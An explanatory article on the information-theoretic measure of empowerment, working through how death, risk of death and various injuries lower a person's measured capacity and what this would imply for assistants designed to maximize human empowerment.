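# Death, injury and temporary incapacity in information-theoretic measures of empowerment

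## Empowerment as a measure of how much a person's actions can change

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure, in bits, of how much an agent's choice of action can change what happens next. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced the idea in 2005, and some researchers have since proposed that AI assistants should act to keep empowerment high for the people they serve. Such an assistant would not need a list of a person's wishes, but its treatment of a death, a crushed hand or an hour under anesthesia would follow from a formula whose inventors were thinking about evolution and robots rather than patients.

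### The channel from action to world

In the standard model, time runs in steps. At each step the agent reads its sensors and picks an action. The action and the present state of the world determine the next state, or at least the probability of each possible next state, and the sensors then detect part of the result. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treat the path from action through world to later sensor reading as a communication channel, in which the action is the signal sent and the later reading is the signal received. On this view, an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control over anything, while an agent that can reliably force the world into either of two distinguishable states has two futures to choose from.

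Claude Shannon's theory of communication supplies the number. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of Y, the average uncertainty about Y before it is observed, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. Suppose a person sets a lamp's switch by tossing a coin. If the wiring is sound, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about the lamp before learning the switch position and none afterwards, so the mutual information is one bit. If the wiring is dead, the mutual information is zero. If the wiring reverses the switch's effect one time in ten, it is about 0.53 bits.

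Now suppose the switch works perfectly, but the owner leaves the lamp on nine evenings out of ten. The mutual information falls to about 0.47 bits. Channel capacity doesn't depend on the owner's habits, because it is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can produce. For this switch, it is one bit.

Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's possible actions to later states or sensor readings. For an agent in a particular state s, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's early years, give it as:

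E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

A is the action, S′ is the state or reading that follows, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions p(a) over actions. Empowerment depends on the current state s as well as on the agent, so the same person has more of it in the street than in a locked closet. When outcomes are noisy, researchers usually find the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with any distribution over the actions and repeatedly shifts probability toward those whose outcomes stand out from the average.

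### Several steps, and what counts as the result

One step seldom reveals much about a situation, so the usual version gives the agent n actions in a row and treats each whole sequence as if it were a single large action:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

The number n is the horizon. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes it as the measure's foresight, meaning that only features of the world that the agent's actions can reach within n steps affect the score.

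The formula above is an endpoint measure, meaning that its output is only the state at the end of the horizon. A person who walks around the room and sits down again therefore counts the same as one who never got up. A trajectory measure takes the whole sequence of states up to the horizon as the output, so it distinguishes the two. This option has existed since the concept was introduced. *Empowerment*, the other 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, uses the final sensor reading but allows the full sequence of readings instead.

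Trajectories bring a complication. An agent that watches the world as it goes will let earlier states influence its later actions, and plain mutual information between actions and states would then include the world's influence on the agent along with the agent's influence on the world. The remedy is directed information, a quantity due to the information theorist James Massey. It adds up, step by step, how much the actions so far reveal about the newest state beyond what the earlier states already reveal:

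E(s) = max over policies of the sum, for t = 1 to n, of I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | s, S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) prefer this kind of definition to the 2005 endpoint formula because it is more general. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) adopt it for a human whom a robot assists. They point out that this measure can never be smaller than the endpoint measure, since the endpoint is part of the trajectory.

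Whether the agent can react while acting is a separate choice from what counts as output. The 2005 formula is "open-loop", meaning that the agent fixes a sequence of n actions in advance and carries it out without responding to what happens. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) keep the endpoint as the output but let the agent adjust to what it observes. They illustrate the difference with two robots on a windy bridge, one of them blindfolded. The open-loop formula underestimates what the sighted robot can do, because that robot can correct its course after each gust. Without wind or any other randomness, the two versions give the same value.

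Measures of empowerment also differ in whose view of the result counts. Klyubin and his co-authors wanted to use the agent's own sensors rather than an all-knowing observer's view. In the paper that allows sequences of readings, they remark that a neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives the effect, they will never know of this control, and it does not count. Later work often uses the full state of the world instead. Jacob Cannell argues for this in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) because an agent that wants its actions to show up in its own sensors can easily get a high score from a mirror, or in a text world from a command that echoes whatever it types. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) takes a middle approach, defining a "sensor" as a matrix that picks out the components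 of the world state that the agent cares to control. The choice matters for people because someone can lose the ability to perceive an effect while keeping the ability to cause it.

### Counting cells on a grid

In a deterministic world the endpoint measure reduces to counting. If each action sequence leads to exactly one state, then nothing about the final state is uncertain to someone who knows the actions, and H(Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ) is zero. The mutual information is then just the entropy of the final state. Entropy is greatest when all the possibilities are equally likely, and the agent can make them so by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and choosing among these sequences at random. Hence

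Eₙ(s) = log₂ (number of states reachable in n steps)

The standard example, from the first of the 2005 papers, is an endless square grid. The agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. The cells exactly k moves away form a diamond-shaped ring of 4k cells. Adding the rings from 1 to n and the starting cell gives 2n(n+1) + 1 cells that the agent can reach in n steps.

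| Steps | Reachable cells | Endpoint measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| 5 | 61 | 5.93 bits |
| 10 | 221 | 7.79 bits |

Being able to stay put increases the number of cells where an agent could finish after ten steps from 121 to 221. An agent forced to move at every step could finish only on cells of one color, if the grid were colored like a chessboard, which gives (n+1)² possible cells after n steps.

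Because the score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable cells, halving that number lowers the score by one bit, whether the agent started with 200 cells or 200 million. Losing a tenth of the cells lowers it by about 0.15 bits. On open ground the score grows slowly with the horizon, rising only from 7.79 to 9.72 bits when the horizon doubles from ten steps to twenty.

A trajectory measure gives quite different figures on the same grid. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that in their deterministic examples it equals log₂ of the number of distinguishable trajectories. On the open grid, each of the five actions leads to a different next cell, so n steps give 5ⁿ distinct paths. Ten steps therefore give 23.22 bits, with each step adding 2.32 bits, whereas the endpoint measure does not count the intermediate steps separately.

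Klyubin and colleagues also put obstacles on the grid. An immovable box lowers the five-step score of a nearby agent from 5.93 to as little as 5.86 bits, because the agent can reach up to three fewer of the 61 cells. Walls lower the score more. In a ten-by-ten maze, the ten-step score ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits. An agent in a dead end can only stay or turn back, so its one-step score is exactly one bit. A box that the agent can push raises the score, because the agent can also control where the box ends up. This gain disappears if the sensor does not register the box, even though the agent can still push it.

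### What a person could do, and the free controller

None of these scores depends on what the agent does. An agent that spends ten steps motionless in the middle of the open grid still scores 7.79 bits, because it could have reached any of 221 cells. In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and his co-authors suggested imagining the agent without its controller, the part that decides, and studying the "empty shell" of the body that remains. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, explicitly assume that the controller behind the action sequences is "completely free to act".

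The distribution p(a) that achieves the maximum is used to score a state, and nobody has to act according to it. On the grid, it amounts to choosing at random among 221 destinations. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent that maximizes its empowerment near a cliff. It may prefer to stand where it could jump off, since that is one more option, but never jump, because the fall would leave it with fewer options. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the influence an agent could have from a state, from effective empowerment, the influence that a given way of behaving actually has. A hiker who climbs to a summit and stays there, with every trail still open, has high potential empowerment, while hikers who keep setting off down different trails are exercising effective empowerment. In the rest of the discussion, "empowerment"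 means potential empowerment.

The assumption of a free controller is convenient, but it overstates what a real person can do. Some sequence of keystrokes that anyone could type today would transfer billions of dollars in cryptocurrency to the typist. Cannell observes that, on a naive reading of the formula, the typist already has that money. By the same reasoning, a burglar who doesn't know the combination of a safe has the same access to it as the owner. Cannell suggests counting only the states that a realistic model of the agent could be expected to reach, but this would bring part of the agent's controller back into the measure.

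Applying the measure to a person therefore requires deciding what belongs to the controller, which the calculation replaces with an ideal one, and what belongs to the shell, which it keeps. The shell clearly includes a broken leg but not ignorance of a lock's combination. Being awake could belong to either, and the 2005 definition does not specify which.

### From an agent's own drive to an aim for assistants

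Evolution gives animals very sparse feedback, often in the form of death, so Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv originally looked for a local signal that could guide an organism in the meantime. Sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account all seemed to them to provide more options. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high avoids getting stuck, and it also avoids dying because death reduces its empowerment to zero.

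In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed applying the measure to people as well as robots, as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which are hard to program because words like "harm" are vague. A robot that maximizes its own empowerment tends to preserve itself. Human empowerment is calculated over a different channel, from the person's actions to the person's sensors. The calculation uses the person's hypothetical actions only to score a state, and the robot then chooses its own real actions to make that score high.

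In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way. The beam is harmless to the robot, whose body can block it. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, and low when the robot stands beside the person and gets in the way. When the robot is far off, its exact position makes no difference. Nobody told the robot about lasers or where the person wanted to go. Salge and Polani call this use of empowerment a heuristic, secondary to whatever job the robot has, and not a complete account of ethical behavior.

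Cannell argues that nearly any long-term goal is easier to reach with more health, knowledge and resources, so an AI need not learn human values in detail and "simply needs to empower us." A selfish machine and an altruistic one would then differ in whose empowerment they compute. A commenter on the essay objected that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them, which is an everyday example of the gap between potential and effective empowerment. Cannell accepted that a long view favors saving over spending, and suggested matching the AI's discount rate to a human one or using learned human values for the short term.

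How well a person's options reflect their ability to get what they want is partly a mathematical question, and Ji and colleagues have answered some of it. They prove that in worlds with finitely many states, a state's empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to a task revealed later, provided that the possible tasks are spread evenly in all directions. If the tasks favor some directions, a highly empowered state may not help at all. In continuous worlds, empowerment can grow without limit while the ability to adapt stays arbitrarily small. Human wishes are surely not spread evenly, which is one reason for the rival approach of goal-based power, a score built from a person's chances of reaching particular goals.

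## Why death has zero capacity and how risk of death lowers the score

Death is the simplest case to calculate because it requires only the assumption that nothing a dead person might do makes any difference. Klyubin and colleagues made this assumption in a footnote to their 2005 maze experiment. They had found that cells with high empowerment tend to have a short average walk to everywhere else, and they remarked that this match would fail if a predator entered the maze, since walking distances don't account for predators. They therefore assumed that once the predator has eaten the agent, "all actions have the same effect." Empowerment then drops to zero, so the scores reflect the danger without a separate rule about predators.

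### From identical outcomes to zero bits

To see why the result is exactly zero, write mutual information as an average over all pairs of action and outcome:

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) p(s′ | a) log₂ [ p(s′ | a) / p(s′) ]

Here p(s′ | a) is the probability of outcome s′ after action a, and p(s′) is the average of these probabilities over the actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. After death, p(s′ | a) is the same for every action, so it equals their average, p(s′). The fraction is therefore 1 and its logarithm is 0, so every term in the sum is zero for any choice of p(a). Channel capacity is the highest value the sum can reach over all choices of p(a), so it is zero too.

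If death is a single absorbing state, counting reachable states gives the same answer, since log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Capacity is also zero if the world keeps changing after the person dies. The weather still changes and neighbors still move house, so H(S′) may be large, but H(S′ | A) is equally large because knowing what the dead person "did" removes none of the uncertainty. A longer horizon doesn't change the result, since ten actions without any effect still have no effect as a sequence, and a trajectory measure adds up ten zeros.

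A model can assign actions to a dead agent even though it can't act. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes the usual convention, in which the agent has the same number of actions in every state and an action without effect leaves it where it was, as when it walks into a wall. None of a dead agent's actions has any effect, so its capacity is zero. A modeler could instead let the available actions vary by state and give the dead only one, doing nothing. The capacity would still be zero, because a channel with only one possible input can't transmit information.

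Later papers present this zero as a strength of the measure. Salge and colleagues equate vanishing empowerment with the agent's death, and say that maximizing empowerment therefore gives an agent "a natural drive for death aversion." *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) studies tasks in which the aim is to keep a system "alive" for as long as possible, such as balancing a pole, and also treats zero empowerment as the natural representation of the system's "death." Salge and Polani point out that the designer doesn't have to add an external penalty for dying. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the designer may have to choose such a penalty, and the agent's caution will depend on its size.

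Death reduces an agent's empowerment to zero, so the loss equals whatever the agent's score was beforehand. A person with a million equally available outcomes would lose 19.93 bits, and a person with a hundred would lose 6.64. This is harmless for a lone agent looking after itself. But an assistant that adds up several people's scores would count the first person's death as exactly three times as bad as the second's, and if it could save only one of them, it would save the one with more options.

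The zero for death depends on how the agent is modelled. Cannell points out in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that the simple formula treats the agent as a black box outside the world, always able to send any sequence of signals. Real agents are physical, and in some futures someone has taken apart the agent's mind or unplugged the wire that carries its output. Software that identified "the agent's actions" with one fixed location in memory would keep counting signals that no longer reached anything. An assistant measuring a person's empowerment therefore gets zero for death only if, in its model of the person, death cuts the link between decisions and limbs.

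### Zero without death

Death gives zero capacity, but a living agent can have zero capacity too. Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain* defines the "worst case" as one in which the agent's actions don't change the probabilities of the outcomes, and calls this equivalent to agent "death." The paper's quotation marks around "death" are needed because many living agents meet this definition.

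In workshop slides with the same title as the paper on continuous systems, Jung (2011) illustrates two ways capacity can be zero. In the first, every action leads to the same next state, as for a person strapped completely still. If the horizon ends at the landing and the output is position, the same is true of a trapeze artist who has let go and will land in the same spot in the net whatever they do on the way down. In the second, the next state varies, but its probabilities are the same for every action. Someone playing a slot machine that ignores which button they press gets varied results but can't influence them.

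Randomness lowers the capacity only when the results of different actions overlap. Jung also shows a case in which each of m actions has several possible results, but no two actions share a result. An observer can then always work out the action from the result, so the capacity is the full log₂ m.

Zero empowerment has little to do with dying itself, as a physical model shows. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) computes empowerment for spins, units that each point one of two ways and can either flip or not. If a unit's sensor reads a nonzero value s, the next reading will be s or −s depending on whether the unit flips, so it has one bit of empowerment. If the reading is zero, the same unit has no bits, because the reading stays at zero either way.

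An agent's empowerment can also be zero because it doesn't know what state the world is in. Salge and colleagues distinguish the empowerment of an agent that knows the state from the empowerment of one that doesn't, and report a proof that the second is never larger. Suppose an electrician has wired a lamp's switch either the right way round or backwards, with equal chances. Someone who knows which way it is wired has one bit of control. For someone who doesn't, the lamp has a 50% chance of being on whether they put the switch up or down, so their capacity is zero even though the switch works.

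Living in a zero-capacity state may still be bad for a person. Salge and Polani cite the psychologist Martin Seligman's 1975 argument that people suffer mental health problems when their actions seem to have random results or no effect. So it's reasonable for an assistant to try to get people out of zero-capacity states. But you can't tell from the capacity alone which of these people is dead. Computing it over a longer horizon distinguishes some cases, since the trapeze artist will climb out of the net, but it can't distinguish death from permanent total restraint.

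Zero is also the lowest possible score, because mutual information is never negative. Jung and colleagues note that this holds in continuous worlds too, even though the entropies whose difference defines it can be negative there. So no condition can score lower than death, and permanent total helplessness scores the same. A person in constant pain who can control nothing except whether one eyelid is open or closed has one bit. An assistant that maximized this measure would always prefer keeping that person alive to letting them die, whatever they had asked for, because the formula includes neither the pain nor the request. Some other measures of power have no such floor. The goal-based score that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare with this one can fall to minus infinity.

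### When death is already certain

The endpoint measure can reach zero well before the person dies. If the person is certain to die within the horizon whatever they do, every sequence of actions leads to the same final state, death, so the capacity is already zero. Klyubin and colleagues found this kind of abrupt loss in their 2008 pole-balancing simulation, where the ten-step score drops to zero as soon as the pole leans too far to save, before it hits the cart.

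A trajectory measure gives a different result because it also counts the steps before death. When a trajectory ends early, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues repeat the absorbing state until the horizon. On the open grid, if the horizon is ten steps and death arrives at a fixed step regardless of what the agent does, each living step offers five distinguishable moves, or 2.32 bits.

| Death arrives at step | Endpoint measure | Trajectory measure |
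|---|---|---|
| 11 or later | 7.79 bits | 23.22 bits |
| 10 | 0 | 20.90 bits |
| 8 | 0 | 16.25 bits |
| 5 | 0 | 9.29 bits |
| 2 | 0 | 2.32 bits |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Cannell mentions in passing, in an answer about how an AI would preserve a person's identity, that an agent about to die "has near zero empowerment", and that empowerment "collapses to zero with time until death." This fits the right-hand column, where the score shrinks by the same amount at each step, but not the middle column, where it is exactly zero throughout the final stretch. The essay's formula is an endpoint measure, since it measures what an agent can do to its input at a single later time. Under this formula, empowerment would collapse gradually only if that later time moved closer as death approached.

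When a patient is dying, it matters a lot whether the assistant uses an endpoint measure or a trajectory measure. With a one-year horizon and a patient certain to die within three months, an endpoint measure taken at the patient's own senses is zero whatever the assistant does, so bringing the patient a telephone scores the same as taking it away. Under the trajectory measure, the telephone counts toward the score on each day the patient has left. Klyubin and colleagues mentioned an intermediate option in 2008, in which the sensor readings begin before the actions have finished, but did not pursue it.

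Here too, the score depends on the choice of output. The zeros in the table assume that all deaths lead to the same dead state. If the output is instead the full state of the world, a dying person's endpoint score is above zero until the moment of death, because they can still change how the world will be at the end of the year, for example by writing a will or planting a tree. From then on, the score is zero on any version of the measure because they can no longer affect anything.

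Deaths beyond the horizon cause the opposite error because they don't affect the score. In the table, an agent that will die at step 11 has the same score as one that will live forever. Salge and Polani call the time horizon a critical limitation of their proposal. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it would need a vastly longer horizon to recognize the later benefits of some restrictions. Their example is environmental policy. Lengthening the horizon creates another problem, because at 150 years an endpoint measure that reads the person's own senses is zero for everyone now alive.

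Most deaths are not certain in this sense. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) describes mortal agents as drifting toward terminal states unless they spend energy to counteract the drift. On this description, an agent's score depends on how well its actions can delay death.

### The price of a risk

Often a person faces some chance of dying that they can't influence, and everything else goes on as usual. The effect on the score follows from the definitions. Let q be the probability of dying before the end of the horizon, whatever the person does, and let D record whether they die. Anyone who sees the outcome can also see whether the person is dead, so the information in the outcome splits into two parts:

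I(A; S′) = I(A; D) + I(A; S′ | D)

The first part is zero, because the actions have no effect on whether the person dies. The second part is an average over two cases. With probability q the person is dead, and the outcome reveals nothing about what they did. With probability 1 − q they are alive, and it reveals as much as it would have done without the risk. The risk therefore multiplies the mutual information by 1 − q for every way of choosing actions, the best way of choosing them stays the same, and

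E = (1 − q)C

where C is the person's empowerment without the risk. Information theorists call this an erasure channel. It resembles a telegraph line that loses a fraction q of the symbols, where the clerk at the far end can see the gaps.

A risk of death lowers capacity more when dying produces the same output as one of the outcomes of living. Suppose a person can turn a lamp on or off, the output is what they see, and "dark" also stands for being dead. A 10% risk of death then lowers the capacity from 1 bit to 0.76 bits, compared with 0.90 bits if death had its own output.

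With N equally available outcomes, the capacity C is log₂ N. A probability q of death reduces the score to (1 − q) log₂ N, which equals log₂ of N^(1−q), so the risk lowers the score exactly as much as cutting the number of outcomes from N to N^(1−q). For N = 100 and q = 1%, N^(1−q) is about 95.5. An assistant that maximizes this score would choose 96 outcomes with no risk of death over 100 with a 1% risk, but it would choose the 100 with the risk over 95 without it.

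| Outcomes available | Risk removed | Outcomes worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 4 |
| 100 | 10% | 36 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | about 129,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | about 749,000 |

The logarithm makes the measure more cautious about death than multiplying the number of outcomes by the chance of surviving, which would justify giving up one outcome in a hundred to remove a 1% risk. The difference grows with the number of outcomes. For a small risk q, the share of N outcomes worth giving up is about q times the natural logarithm of N, which is 4.6 times q for a hundred outcomes and 13.8 times q for a million. For someone with a million outcomes, removing a one-in-a-million risk is therefore worth giving up 13 of them.

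This scoring would make an assistant overprotective in some settings, but it would also favor some startling gambles. Doubling a person's outcomes adds one bit to their capacity C, so a gamble that doubles them at a risk of death q raises the score whenever (1 − q)(C + 1) is greater than C, or q is less than 1/(C + 1). For a person with a million outcomes, the limit is 4.8%. For a person with a hundred, it is 13%. Few people would accept a one-in-twenty-one chance of death to have two million options instead of one million, and presumably fewer still would want a machine to accept it for them. A designer could rule out such gambles by adding a penalty for death, but the measure would then lose the feature that Salge and Polani recommended.

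The two kinds of measure also differ when death comes at an unknown moment. If the agent on the open grid has a 1% chance of dying at each of its ten steps, it has a 90.4% chance of being alive at the end, so its endpoint score falls by 9.6%, from 7.79 to 7.04 bits. Its trajectory score falls by only 5.3%, from 23.22 to 21.98 bits, because if the agent dies at step nine, its first eight moves still count.

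In practice, q is the assistant's estimate. Salge and Polani observe that uncertainty reduces empowerment in the same way whether it comes from real noise in the world or from a badly trained model. An assistant that wrongly believed a staircase to be deadly would give up options to keep a person off it, just as if the danger were real. The same discount applies when the risk comes before the assistant computes the score. In Salge and Polani's usual procedure, the assistant chooses the action that leads to the highest average empowerment in the next state. If the person may be dead by then with probability q, the average is (1 − q) times C plus q times zero, or (1 − q)C, the same result as for the erasure channel.

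### The edge of a cliff

In the cases so far, the person could not affect whether they died. A person at the top of a cliff can choose to jump, so death becomes one of the outcomes they could bring about. The agent in Salge and Polani's cliff example values the jump as an additional option but never takes it.

On the ten-step grid, the option to jump to its death adds very little to the agent's score. On open ground the agent could reach 221 cells, but on the last row before a fatal drop, 100 of those lie beyond the edge, which leaves 121. The dead state makes 122, or 6.93 bits, compared with 7.79 bits far inland. The agent would move away from the edge even if it never slipped, because it can reach more cells inland. The benefit of being able to jump appears only in comparison with a fenced edge, where the agent can reach the same 121 cells but can't jump, and its score is 0.012 bits lower.

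Salge and Polani add that the agent needs a correct model of what happens when it steps off the cliff. An agent that took the foot of the cliff for ordinary ground would see the fall as a quick way to new places. They also note that if the agent's movements are noisy, maximizing empowerment keeps it back from the edge, because it cannot be sure of avoiding an accidental fall. They compare this to on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a learner judges each position by its actual behavior, including slips, and so stays farther from a drop than a learner that assumes it will act perfectly in future.

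Even a small risk of falling is enough to favour the fence. Suppose that without it the agent has a probability q of falling before its ten steps begin. Its average score at the unfenced edge is then (1 − q) × 6.93 bits, while the fence gives 6.92 bits with no risk. The fence gives the higher score once q is above roughly 0.17%, or about one in 600. An assistant looking after a person on that path would put up the fence if it thought a fall was more likely than that, and otherwise leave the edge open.

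The score reflects only the risk of accidental death. A hiker admiring the view and a suicidal person at the same cliff edge have the same score, because the formula replaces each person's decisions with those of an ideal controller that can choose any action. The difference between them would affect the assistant's choice only if the assistant also predicted each person's next action and used that prediction to work out the next state.

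## How injury lowers measured capacity

Death makes all of a person's actions equivalent, but most injuries leave many of them effective. An injury damages the channel from actions to outcomes in one or more of four ways: the person may have fewer actions, act more slowly, act less precisely, or have fewer senses to detect the results. A crushed hand can involve all four. Salge and Polani expect a robot that maximizes human empowerment to remove threats that would maim a person as well as those that would kill. How much the robot would give up to prevent a particular injury depends on how many bits of empowerment the injury would remove.

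### Fewer actions and slower actions

When a person loses some actions, the maximum in the formula runs over the ones that remain:

E = max over p(a), for a among the remaining actions, of I(A; S′ | s)

An agent's score after an injury can't exceed its score before, because the uninjured agent could have chosen to use only the actions that remain. On the open grid with a ten-step horizon, how far the score falls depends a good deal on which actions the agent loses.

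| Actions lost | Reachable cells | Endpoint measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 221 | 7.79 bits |
| North | 121 | 6.92 bits |
| Staying put | 121 | 6.92 bits |
| North and east | 66 | 6.04 bits |
| North and south | 21 | 4.39 bits |

Losing the ability to stand still lowers an agent's empowerment as much as losing the ability to walk north. Losing two opposite directions lowers empowerment far more than losing two neighboring ones, because the agent can then move only along a line.

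An injury does not lower measured capacity if the remaining actions can produce all the same outcomes. Someone who can switch a lamp on or off with either hand still has one bit of control over it after breaking a wrist. The spare hand raises measured capacity only if the calculation allows for a second injury within the horizon. Pain does not lower capacity either, unless it changes what the person can do, because an ideal controller would walk on a badly bruised foot as readily as on a sound one.

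Slowness works through the horizon. If an agent covers only a fraction v of its former distance in each step, its n steps take it as far as vn steps used to, and on the open grid

E = log₂ (2vn(vn + 1) + 1)

when vn is a whole number. Halving the speed over ten steps cuts the reachable cells from 221 to 61 and the score from 7.79 to 5.93 bits. With longer horizons, the loss approaches two bits, since half the radius encloses a quarter of the area. In a corridor, where the agent can move only two ways, the cells fall from 21 to 11 and the loss is 0.93 bits. A limp therefore costs more in an open field than in a hallway.

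A slow agent with twenty steps can reach the same 221 cells as a fast one with ten, so how much slowness lowers the score depends partly on the horizon the designer chooses. In an enclosed space, a long enough horizon removes the effect completely. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent with 100 steps could get from any square of a ten-by-ten maze to any other, which gives every position the same score, log₂ 100 or 6.64 bits. A limping agent gets the same score once it has time to reach every square. A trajectory measure would still give the limping agent a lower score. If the slow agent on the open grid makes one choice every two steps, it gets 11.61 bits over ten steps instead of 23.22.

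### Noisier actions

Suppose the agent on the open grid still has its five actions, but one time in five it performs one of the other four at random. For N actions with separate results and a probability ε of slipping, the one-step capacity is

C = log₂ N − H(ε) − ε log₂ (N − 1)

where H(ε) is the uncertainty about whether a slip has occurred. With N = 5 and ε = 0.2, the first term is 2.32 bits. Not knowing whether the agent slipped takes away 0.72 bits, and not knowing which of the four wrong actions it performed takes away 0.2 × 2, or 0.40 bits. That leaves 1.20 bits, about as much as 2.3 perfectly reliable actions would give.

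An agent with only three reliable actions has 1.58 bits. An assistant maximizing capacity would therefore favor an operation that steadied three of a person's five movements, even if it eliminated the other two. Capacity also depends on whether failures are recognizable. If the agent's limb gave way one time in five, and this could not be confused with any of the five actions, capacity would be 0.8 × 2.32, or 1.86 bits. Slips reduce capacity by more than twice as much as visible failures because each slip looks like an action the agent intended. Capacity reaches zero when the slip probability ε is 0.8, since every result is then equally likely whatever the agent attempts. If the limb never did what the agent intended, capacity would rise to 0.32 bits, because each result would rule out one intention.

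Real movements vary continuously, and for these Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, use a formula from radio engineering. For movement in a single direction, it comes to

C = ½ log₂ (1 + P/N)

where P is the variance of the movements a person can command and N is now the variance of the noise. If P is 100 times N, the capacity is 3.33 bits. Doubling the size of a tremor multiplies N by four and lowers the capacity to 2.35 bits. Halving the person's range of movement divides P by four and has exactly the same effect. In this model, a weak arm and a shaky one are the same injury.

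Noise from outside the body can lower a person's empowerment in the same way as a tremor does, for example when they walk through a jostling crowd. In a simulation in the same paper, two disc-shaped agents moved around on a plane. When the second agent steered at random, the first lost a substantial amount of empowerment where the two were likely to collide. It lost much less when it could predict the second agent's path.

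### Lost senses

If a person learns about the final state only through a sensor reading Z, then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; S′)

because the reading can't contain more information about the actions than the state does. Suppose the agent on the open grid can no longer sense how far north or south it is, only how far east or west. Its 221 cells then produce just 21 different readings, and its score falls from 7.79 to 4.39 bits. An agent that senses everything but can't move north or south gets the same score. If the first agent loses its sense of position altogether, it scores zero, as if it were dead, although it can still walk to any of the 221 cells.

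On this grid, these losses don't lower a measure based on world states, because the agent can still reach the same cells. The choice between the two measures would affect what an assistant did for a blind person. Replacing a silent lamp with one that announces whether it is on raises the person's score by up to one bit if the output is what they sense, but doesn't change it if the output is the state of the world. Published descriptions don't always distinguish the two. In their paper on noise, Salge and colleagues first describe the channel as ending in a world state, and then define it with the agent's sensor.

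Blindness can still lower a score based on world states. A person who can't see the current state of the world may not know which action will have which effect, like the person who doesn't know how the electrician wired the lamp. Like the blindfolded robot on the windy bridge, they also can't correct a movement while making it, which the open-loop formula doesn't account for.

Even when the measure is computed from the person's own senses, losing a sense lowers the score only if the person can influence what that sense detects. In grid experiments with a box, Salge and colleagues report that the agent's ability to perceive the box did not affect the score when the box was immovable. Similarly, losing the ability to see the stars would not lower a person's score. The effects of injuries therefore overlap, because once an agent can't move the box, losing the ability to sense it lowers the score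 no further. Going deaf would lower a pianist's score more than it would lower the score of someone whose hands no longer work.

### What the logarithm does to small losses

Losing one of N equally available outcomes lowers measured capacity by log₂ N − log₂ (N − 1) bits. That is one bit for someone with two options, 0.32 bits for someone with five, and 0.0065 bits for someone with 221. An assistant that adds up bits across people would therefore keep a person with two options from losing one, even if about 150 people with 221 options each had to lose one instead.

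The measure seems to favor the worst-off only when an injury removes single outcomes, because losing one outcome lowers capacity more for someone who has few. Most injuries instead remove an ability that combines with all the others. Someone who can walk to any of 221 cells and also switch a lamp on or off has 442 possible outcomes. Losing the lamp halves them, which lowers capacity by one bit, the same loss as for someone who could only work a lamp. If each of a person's fingers controls something separate, the measure treats losing the last working finger as equal to losing the first of ten, though most people would surely consider losing the last one worse.

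### Measurements of the human motor channel

The psychologist Paul Fitts applied information theory to human movement in the 1950s, long before anyone had defined empowerment. *Evaluation of the Leap Motion Controller as a New Contact-Free Pointing Device* explains the analogy: the distance of an aimed movement corresponds to the signal, its scatter corresponds to the noise, and the motor system is a channel with a capacity in bits per second. The difficulty of hitting a target of width W at distance D is

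ID = log₂ (D/W + 1)

A button two centimeters wide and 14 centimeters away has a difficulty of three bits. A person who takes 0.6 seconds to hit it has a throughput of five bits per second. Over many targets, movement time t rises linearly with difficulty ID, so t = a + b × ID. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* notes that the constants a and b depend on the person or the device. A large b means low throughput.

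*Trajectory formation principles are the same after mild or moderate stroke* used this method to compare people who had had a stroke with healthy people of the same age and with young adults. Each person made 40 reaching movements at each level of difficulty. Throughput was 6.42 bits per second (82%) lower after a stroke than in the healthy people of the same age, which implies roughly 1.4 bits per second against 7.8. The constant a did not differ significantly between the groups. The strokes had therefore slowed people more when the movement required more precision. This slowing combines slowness with noise, since a person with an unsteady arm can often be more accurate by taking more time.

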